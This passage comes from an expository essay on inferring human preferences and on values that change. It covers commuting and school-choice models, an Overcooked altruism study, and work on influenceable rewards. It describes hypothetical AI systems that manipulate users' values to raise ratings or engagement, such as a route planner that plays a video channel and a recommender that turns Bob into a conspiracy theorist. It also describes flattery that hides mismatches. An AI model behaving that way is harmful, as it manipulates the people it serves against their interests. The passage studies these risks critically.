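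McCarthy (1982) used other surveys from before and after the opening and reached a more favourable conclusion, that the weights estimated before BART were transferable. After he updated the model to reflect BART's presence, its predictions were generally accurate compared with those of a model re-estimated entirely on the later data. This is compatible with Train's result, since the update could supply information about BART that the old choices did not reveal.

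### Twenty years of commuting in Toronto

Planners often need forecasts for 20 years or more, and these assume that travellers' tastes will stay the same. Fox, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice*, tested this assumption with surveys of the Toronto area from 1986, 1996, 2001 and 2006. Each survey recorded more than 50,000 trips to work. They fitted models of where people worked and how they got there, then used the weights from each year to predict choices in the other years.

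They measured success with a *transfer index*:

(LL of old weights − LL of crude model) / (LL of new weights − LL of crude model).

LL is the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. All three terms use data from the new year. The crude model reproduces only the share of commuters using each mode and their average trip length. An index of 1 means the old weights fit as well as weights estimated from the new data, and an index of 0 means they fit no better than the crude model.

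The table averages the indices by the number of years between the two surveys. It includes predictions of earlier years from later ones. The 2001 survey lacked the age data that the fullest model needed.

| Years between surveys | Time, distance and cost | With car ownership | With car ownership, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | – |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.66 | – |
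| 20 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Fox and colleagues describe a general decline in transferability over time, but also write that their averages show no link between the two. The decline is clearer in forecasts of later years alone, where the average index for the model with car ownership falls from 0.75 over five years to 0.68 over 20. The choice of features mattered more than the length of time, and adding car ownership improved all 12 transfers.

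Some preferences were also much more stable than others. Compared with 1986, the weights on travel time and distance changed by 9% to 20% on average, depending on the year and the model, while the weights on cost changed by 36% to 161%. The least stable terms were the constants, which cover everything the model does not measure about a mode or destination. One constant made jobs in the city centre more attractive in 1986 but less attractive in 2006.

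Rising incomes may explain part of the change in cost weights. Fox and colleagues tried reducing people's sensitivity to cost in line with economic growth per person. In 13 of 18 tests, this fitted the new data better than the two alternatives they tried. People value money for what it buys, and losing a dollar matters less to someone who has more money. The weight on cost therefore reflects both what commuters wanted and how rich they were, much as Miriam's apparent liking for vaccination depended on how well the vaccine worked.

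The old weights did help predict some large changes. Local public transport carried 20.3% of commuters in 1986 and 12.7% in 2006. The 1986 model predicted 9.4% for 2006, which was closer than assuming no change. The model was also much more accurate than that assumption for car drivers, but less accurate for car passengers. It predicted only 45% of the growth in average trip length between 1986 and 1996. These tests used the actual travel times, jobs and car ownership of the later years, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

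Earlier studies leave a similar impression. Four of the six statistical tests that Fox and colleagues reviewed supported transfer, mostly over ten years or less. In Helsinki, however, three of the four weights on features such as travel time were unstable after only seven years.

### Why economists estimate preferences

Economists make a similar argument for inferring rewards. In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised the equations that governments used to forecast the effects of their policies. The equations described how people had behaved under earlier policies, but people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can make the equations wrong.

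Inflation is the standard example of the *Lucas critique*. For years, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect it and build it into wages, and the old relationship breaks down. In IRL terms, the government is relying on a copied policy. Economists usually respond to the critique by building a *structural* model, in which they estimate people's preferences and constraints, then work out how people would behave under the new rules.

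*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on choices about risk. The data recorded the guaranteed sum of money that people considered equal in value to a gamble with two possible outcomes. Two economic models explained these valuations by preferences and attitudes to risk, while two machine-learning methods fitted patterns in the data without assuming that people had preferences.

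The machine-learning methods were slightly more accurate for most groups of people when training and test data came from the same group. When the researchers trained on some groups and tested on another, the economic models were more reliable. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, one of the two economic models, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods.

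This human evidence supports the comparative conclusion and resembles AIRL's results, in which the state-only reward did worse on the intact ant but better on the damaged one. The economic models' advantage almost disappeared when all the groups had valued the same gambles, so they were better at handling new gambles rather than new people. The more reliable method can still be quite inaccurate, as the error of 2.62 times the best achievable one shows.

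In a 2006 paper, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a structural model against a randomised experiment in Mexico. The government had begun paying poor families whose children attended school, starting in some villages before others. Todd and Wolpin modelled how parents decide about schooling and having children, and estimated the model without data on how families behaved after receiving the subsidy. They could still predict its effect because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, so parents' responses to differences in wages between families showed how they would respond to a payment for attendance. The predicted effects tracked those in the experiment, and Todd and Wolpin then used the model to find a payment schedule that it predicted would increase schooling further at a similar cost.

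Work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues helps to explain why a subsidy is a favourable case. They study which predictions about new circumstances the data can determine even when many rewards fit the old behaviour. Suppose that r and r′ differ only by shaping, so

r′ = r + γPΦ − Φ,

where PΦ is the average of Φ over the next state under the dynamics P. If the government adds a known payment c to some actions, r + c and r′ + c still differ by the same shaping term. The dynamics have not changed, so both rewards predict the same new behaviour, and an observer doesn't need to know which is right. If P changes instead, the two rewards may predict different behaviour, as they did when the exits were swapped.

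The observer must also know the payment's value in units of the reward, though. If the government pays 100 pesos, the observer needs to know how much 100 pesos are worth to the family. Some other changes in payoffs are harder to account for. If the government halves the cost of one action, the effect depends on the original cost, which shaping may have hidden. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' framework covers such proportional changes and changes in the available options, and they give examples of both predictable and unpredictable cases.

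In 2014, Boston changed which public schools each family could apply to. A typical applicant in the earlier of the two main entry grades gained three schools, lost 16 and kept nine. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*, used families' earlier rankings of schools to predict their rankings after the reform. They published their predictions before the reform, so they could not try several models and report the one that happened to fit. Todd and Wolpin, by contrast, had held out existing data.

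Pathak and Shi also published predictions from a simple rule that assumed families choose schools with better test results and, among equally good ones, the school closest to home. The rule did as well as the preference models in one of the two grades. The preference models performed inconsistently mostly because the forecasts of who would apply were wrong. When Pathak and Shi supplied the characteristics of the actual applicants, the preference models consistently beat the rule. Refitting the models to choices made after the reform did not significantly improve their accuracy, which suggests that the relevant preferences had remained stable.

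The conditions in Boston suited the method well. Families listed many schools in order, and the assignment system gave them no reason to misstate their preferences. Most of the schools and all of the important features, such as distance, were already familiar. Even so, in one grade an error about the circumstances canceled the preference models' advantage.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

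Travel times and school rankings cover only a small part of what people value. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used IRL to study altruism. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player cooked onion soup in a kitchen beside another cook, who had to walk much further to fetch onions. The player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this left the player less time to make soup. The players did not know that the other cook was a computer program.

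In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. Individuals varied a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 respectively. The difference between the groups can't be attributed to culture alone, because they also differed in other ways. For example, women made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players, and the researchers suggest that gender and political leaning may also affect sharing.

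Oliveira and colleagues inferred a separate reward for each group from short recordings that began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it down. They tested the rewards in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made helping easier and some harder. For each layout, they divided the average inferred reward along a path that shared an onion by the average along a path that cooked with it. In all six layouts, this ratio was higher for the reward learned from Latino players.

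The next test replaced onions with money. An agent with a regular income had to decide at each step whether to give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers translated the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". The reward for having the resource was 1 for both trained agents. The reward for the other agent having it was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 for the one trained on White players. The researchers also added a penalty for running out of money. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often.

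The translation nearly guaranteed this result. The two agents faced the same task and differed only in how much they valued the other agent having money. If both plan optimally, the one with the higher weight must keep the other agent supplied at least as well, measured by the discounted total that both maximise. The test shows that the inferred numbers can drive behaviour in a new task. But the researchers themselves did the most difficult step, which was recognising that giving away an onion and giving away money express the same value.

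Oliveira and colleagues also report no human games in the new layouts, so there are no human choices to compare with the agents' behaviour. They leave to future research whether the two groups of people would differ in the donation task. They mention that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, which is a reason to doubt that altruism transfers so simply. The study's senior author, Rajesh Rao, suggests in the University of Washington's announcement that a company could use this approach to adapt an AI system to a culture before releasing it there. The experiment does not yet show that the learned values would match that culture's behaviour in even one new task.

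### One reward in several environments

The theorems for several environments require a fixed reward, but most human data come from a changing population rather than one person. Each Toronto survey sampled the households living in the region at the time, and the region's population grew by 45% over 20 years. The Boston forecasts used the rankings of earlier applicants to predict those of later ones. These data can show that the overall mix of preferences stayed much the same, which is enough to plan the number of train seats or school places. But the average might not change even if half the commuters came to enjoy walking and the other half came to dislike it.

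McFadden's second round of interviews came closer to what the theorems require, because it returned to the same people after the transport system had changed, but it covered only about two years. The *Overcooked* players also took part in several rounds, and their behaviour changed within minutes. In the second round, they worked in the worse kitchen, where the program helped some of them. Those players shared significantly more when they returned to the better kitchen for the third round. The layout was the same as in the first round, so a fixed reward for sharing onions could not explain the difference. The players' values may have changed, or they may have valued returning a favour all along, in which case the reward must depend on who helped whom earlier.

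Using a second environment also assumes that the expert wants the same thing in both. The two-exit problem offers no way to check this, because its two layouts provide just enough evidence to separate the expert's liking for an action from its liking for a destination. If the expert's preferences had changed between layouts, the calculation would still give an answer, but the wrong one. Data with more actions or more environments can reveal such a change, because a single reward may then fail to fit all the data.

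The guarantee for several environments also assumes that the learner knows how noisy people's choices are. In Toronto, the models' weights had to shrink by 7% to 15% in later years because choices had become harder to explain. The learner must also know the dynamics, but Train's walking times for buses were wrong. Human data therefore meet the theorems' conditions only roughly. They come closest when the reward concerns something easy to measure, such as travel time, over a fairly short period.

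### Predicting choices and serving people

Even a perfect forecast of people's choices can be a poor basis for advice. McFadden notes that drivers are more sensitive to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking, than to hidden ones, such as their car's loss in value. Suppose that driving to work costs a commuter $16 a day in lost value and the train costs $10. If she notices only half of the lost value, she treats driving as costing $8 and takes the car. A model that gives hidden costs half the weight of visible ones will predict this correctly. But a planner that maximises the same reward will keep choosing the car for her, and she will lose $6 a day without having decided that driving was worth the extra money.

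The model could describe a real preference if she valued the enjoyment of driving at $6 or more. Her choice alone does not show which explanation is right, as with the commuter who had never heard of the back road. The difference matters immediately to anyone who wants to help her, though it may not matter to a forecaster until the circumstances change.

The Boston and Mexico models describe the school choices parents made for their children. The models' accuracy is not evidence that the children were better off or would have made the same choices.

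Oliveira and colleagues raise a related concern about groups. If prejudice and discrimination are common in a community, a system that learns from its behaviour may learn them too. They suggest filters that block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. Such filters may be sensible, but their standard comes from outside the observed behaviour, so someone still has to decide which parts of that behaviour express values worth preserving.

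McFadden partly defends treating choices as evidence of people's interests. People know that their perceptions can mislead them, so they adopt protective rules, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of judging by eye. Simple models of self-interest are therefore often approximately right, even if nobody consciously reasons that way. But he notes that perceptions are especially unreliable when people choose among unfamiliar options. The choices people make soon after a large change may therefore be the least reliable guide to what is good for them, although they are the first new evidence a learner would receive.

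## Values that change with the world

The argument's fifth premise is that people's values stay the same while the world changes. The transfer experiments can't support this premise, because they kept the true reward fixed by design. Fu and colleagues disabled the ant's front legs but kept scoring it for running forward. But a human runner who loses the use of a leg may take up chess and come to care about it more than running.

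### Four things that can happen to a value

Suppose again that driverless taxis come to the commuter's city. Her values might stay the same but lead her to a different choice. She has always wanted a short trip, and the taxi is quicker than her car, so she takes the taxi. The maze and ant experiments resemble this case.

Some of her values may never have been settled for the new situation. The taxis film everyone they pass, and the police would like the recordings. She cares about both privacy and crime, but she has never had to decide how much of this kind of privacy to give up for more safety. There may be no preference yet for a learner to find, whereas in the lava example Alice disliked lava all along and had merely left it out of the reward. The same can happen when concepts change, as with Shah's voters who copy themselves.

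A passenger's values may also change through experience or argument. After a year of reading in the taxi, she might come to enjoy the quiet hour so much that she would choose a slower route. The AI system may also change her values. Suppose the company trains its route planner to earn high passenger ratings, and passengers who watch the in-car video channel tend to give higher ones. The planner could learn to play the channel until she would rather keep watching than arrive early.

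A commuter who has started to prefer longer trips would behave the same way whether the books or the video channel had changed her, so an observer could not tell which had. The behaviour of the *Overcooked* players who shared more after the program had helped them was similarly ambiguous.

### Experiences and tools that change what people want

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative, meaning that a person can't know beforehand what the experience will be like and that it changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the usual example. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) conclude that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from such experiences. Transformative experiences also make a person's values harder for a system to learn. Someone without children who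 honestly describes what they would want as a parent is partly guessing, so asking better questions won't remove the uncertainty.

Technology can change the values of many people at once. Tomašev and colleagues treat norms as shared solutions to coordination problems. A technical breakthrough can change the payoffs and make an old solution obsolete. In the commuter's street, for example, people with cars may feel obliged to give lifts to neighbours without them. Once a taxi costs almost nothing, that obligation may fade. A system that learned it from 20 years of lifts would then enforce a custom that no longer helps anyone.

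Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe a less direct route. Tools make some actions easy and others hard and direct people's attention, which in turn affects what people come to want. The studies they cite found differences in attention and sensitivity to reward between users of different media. They call it plausible that changes in attention also affect what people seek in the long run. If they are right, the fourth and fifth premises tend to fail together, because a technology that creates unfamiliar situations is also likely to change the people who face them.

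### Different lives, different values

As mentioned earlier, Wei Dai objected to ambitious value learning on the grounds that different experiences would give people different values. On this view, an observer who placed someone in a series of simulated lives would be studying many different people, and could not combine their behaviour into one complete and consistent utility function.

Shah suggested that the observer start from the person as they are now, leave all their real memories in place, and add simulated experiences only from the present onward. But he also conceded that if different experiences produce different values, the project of finding a true human utility function is "doomed", as is any other framework in which an AI system optimises expected utility.

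Dai thought the situation might be less bad, and proposed learning in two stages. The system would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. They might want a safe place to think, other people to talk to and some help from the AI system, with no other powerful force influencing them. The system would then work out which future lives meet those conditions and learn values only from those lives.

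This proposal replaces one behaviour model with another. Shah pointed out that it assumes people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most of its kind but could still be wrong. For example, people might ask for freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the system argue with them about their values. Dai agreed, and admitted to wanting that freedom only because there was no safe way to let an AI system make such arguments.

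Careful deliberation might not lead everyone to the same values. Shah thought that two people could end up with different goals if each heard a convincing moral argument that the other didn't. Another participant hoped that the order in which people hear arguments would rarely affect what they care about most. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on this.

Even people who agree about every familiar case may disagree about a new one. Suppose two friends both want to stay healthy, and with today's medicine they make the same choices. Then surgeons offer to replace most of the body with machinery that never falls ill. One friend accepts, but the other is horrified because by health she meant the health of the body she already has. Nobody could have predicted this disagreement from their medical records, and the friends may not have known about it themselves. Dai's second stage would therefore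 probably produce a range of values, and somebody would still have to decide how to combine them.

### Past, present or future values

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should optimise when it knows exactly how a person's values will change. They extend the usual model of states and actions by adding θ, the person's *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The dynamics become

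T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. The system's choices can therefore change the standard by which the person will judge them.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while leaving him alone returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores them at −100 and 100. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

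| Values used to score each step | Always leave him alone | Always show him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob had at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Those Bob has at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Those Bob has at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that optimises for Bob's values at each moment accepts one bad step in exchange for two good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do something similar when developers train them to maximise clicks over time. Optimising for Bob's final values gives the system even more reason to influence him, because his original objection no longer counts at all. They compare optimising for final values to training language models on people's judgements of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

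Using Bob's starting values seems to give the right result, but it can also cause harm. If Bob had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, and would lead him back whenever he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one even after he comes to hate it.

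Planning less far ahead would protect Bob. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns 0, judged by the values he holds at each moment, while leaving him alone earns 20. But other kinds of influence attract only a short-sighted system, such as clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later loses the reader's trust.

A system could also compromise between the different Bobs. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. If a system scores the three steps by a mixture of Bob's starting and final values, it will leave him alone unless the final values get more than 55% of the weight. We can't determine the right weight from Bob's behaviour. The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same to both Bobs, which is doubtful.

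Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with exactly the same rewards and dynamics. Diana is tired and lying on the sofa with her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad she got it and wants more nudges. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, yet no rule that considers only the rewards and dynamics can distinguish the two cases. A fuller description might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant.

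They compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in each. The most cautious one allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also prevents the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

### Norms for a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They accept that a system can handle some changes by serving *informed* preferences, meaning what a person would want after learning more or thinking harder. This works when people discover that a food makes them ill, but not when their values drift or they deliberately adopt a new way of life, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

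Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with the norms of its role. They suggest that an assistant should stay uncertain about what the person wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and respect other people's interests. It should also let the person's values grow without manipulating or restricting them. They argue that developers already train systems in roughly this way, because the people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, rather than report what they themselves would like.

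Roles supply some of the information that the numbers for Bob and Diana leave out. People hire personal trainers to push them when they are reluctant, but they don't ask video sites to do this. Still, the Bob and Diana examples make it hard to draw the line between helping values grow and manipulating them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details for society to negotiate. Norms for assistants can also go out of date, but they are narrower than a person's whole set of values, and people can revise them openly. This approach relies much less on portable values because the system doesn't have to carry a complete account of what someone wants into the future.

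### What may stay the same

The fifth premise can be useful even if it isn't true of every value. Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing urges, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. They cite research finding that people in many cultures organise their values around a few shared themes, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and other work finding that such values persist over time. People often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) adds that people who temporarily compromise their values tend to return to them.

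However, broad values such as security survive almost any change largely because they give little guidance on specific choices. The commuter can value security all her life, but that doesn't settle whether the police should have the taxi's recordings. Some narrower preferences also last, such as the Toronto commuters' dislike of long trips, but the evidence for them concerns familiar choices.

Values may also change in patterns that a learner could predict. In surveys that Kanwal and Tran cite, values differ between generations in ways linked to economic security, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed to the conditions people experience early in life. Individuals also change with age. Adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their friends' opinions, and older people care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming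 that people in the same cognitive state tend to change in the same way. If that is true, records of many people could reveal how one person's values are likely to develop.

A correct forecast of someone's future values doesn't show that a system should serve those values now or help bring them about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences can adapt to oppression or addiction, and such adaptation may be predictable. Forecasts would also be least reliable for technologies unlike any that earlier generations had encountered.

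### Learning continuously

A system that keeps learning can avoid much of this difficulty, because an inferred reward has to stay valid only until the next update. That is a far weaker requirement than portability. If the commuter comes to love her quiet hour, the system can detect the change within weeks and choose the slower route. When a new question arises, such as what to do with the recordings, it can ask her and give her time to think.

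Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of this arrangement. It represents a person's values as a point, and the values that would suit the current environment as another point, which moves at speed v. At each step the person moves a fraction w of the way towards the second point. The person also moves a fraction α towards the assistant's picture of their values, because the assistant keeps presenting the world in those terms. Meanwhile, the assistant moves its picture a fraction λ towards the person's current values. With steady change and a single user, the person ends up behind the environment by

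(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant's influence, the lag would be v/w. With the defaults α = λ = 0.1, the assistant doubles it. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the increase to 20%, so faster learning shrinks the effect but never removes it.

Users may find this effect hard to notice. The distance between a person and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α, so checking how accurate that picture is can't reveal how far the assistant has held the person back. In simulations of a sudden shock, strongly influenced users kept relying on their assistants while both remained stuck with outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap* and show that flattery makes it worse by hiding even the mismatch that exists.

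The model rests on strong assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues chose the strength of the assistant's influence instead of measuring it, and they assume that each environment has a best set of values, though they don't claim those values are morally right. They cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's views. In one, short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This shows that AI systems can move people towards new beliefs, but not that assistants hold people to old values. Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's influence when the person's values no longer suit the environment. The assistant would have to identify which values do suit it, and nobody has explained how it could do so.

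Fast updating also has a drawback, because a new answer doesn't always reflect a new value. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over about two weeks and saw six of the comparisons repeatedly. On average, they changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. For the least stable participants, models trained on one session generally made more errors as time passed.

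Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a system should probably follow their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also needs people's reasons. A system that updates quickly will learn from tired answers as readily as from considered ones, while one that updates slowly will miss real changes of mind.

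Continued learning helps least when the system itself has changed what a person wants. Once the system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it will correctly learn from further training that he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may therefore fail to undo lock-in.

Ideally, a system would have no power over what it learns. The essay *reward function learning the value function* calls such a learning process "uninfluenceable" and gives the example of a household robot that doesn't yet know whether its task is cooking or washing. If the owner has already decided, the robot can only discover the answer. The commuter's future values, by contrast, depend partly on what her assistant does in the meantime.

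Another possibility is to count only the values she would have developed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues include this as one of their eight objectives, but object that it excludes improvements that a good teacher or therapist could bring about. It is also unclear what her life would have been like without the assistant, especially if everyone around her uses one too.

Dai's two-stage proposal suggests a third answer, which is to count later values if people reached them in a way they had endorsed beforehand. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, also called Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health, her earlier instruction is a good reason to distrust the later one. If she has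 simply reconsidered, holding her to the earlier instruction would be lock-in. And if another assistant had talked her into the diet in the first place, it is hard to see why her earlier wishes should take priority.
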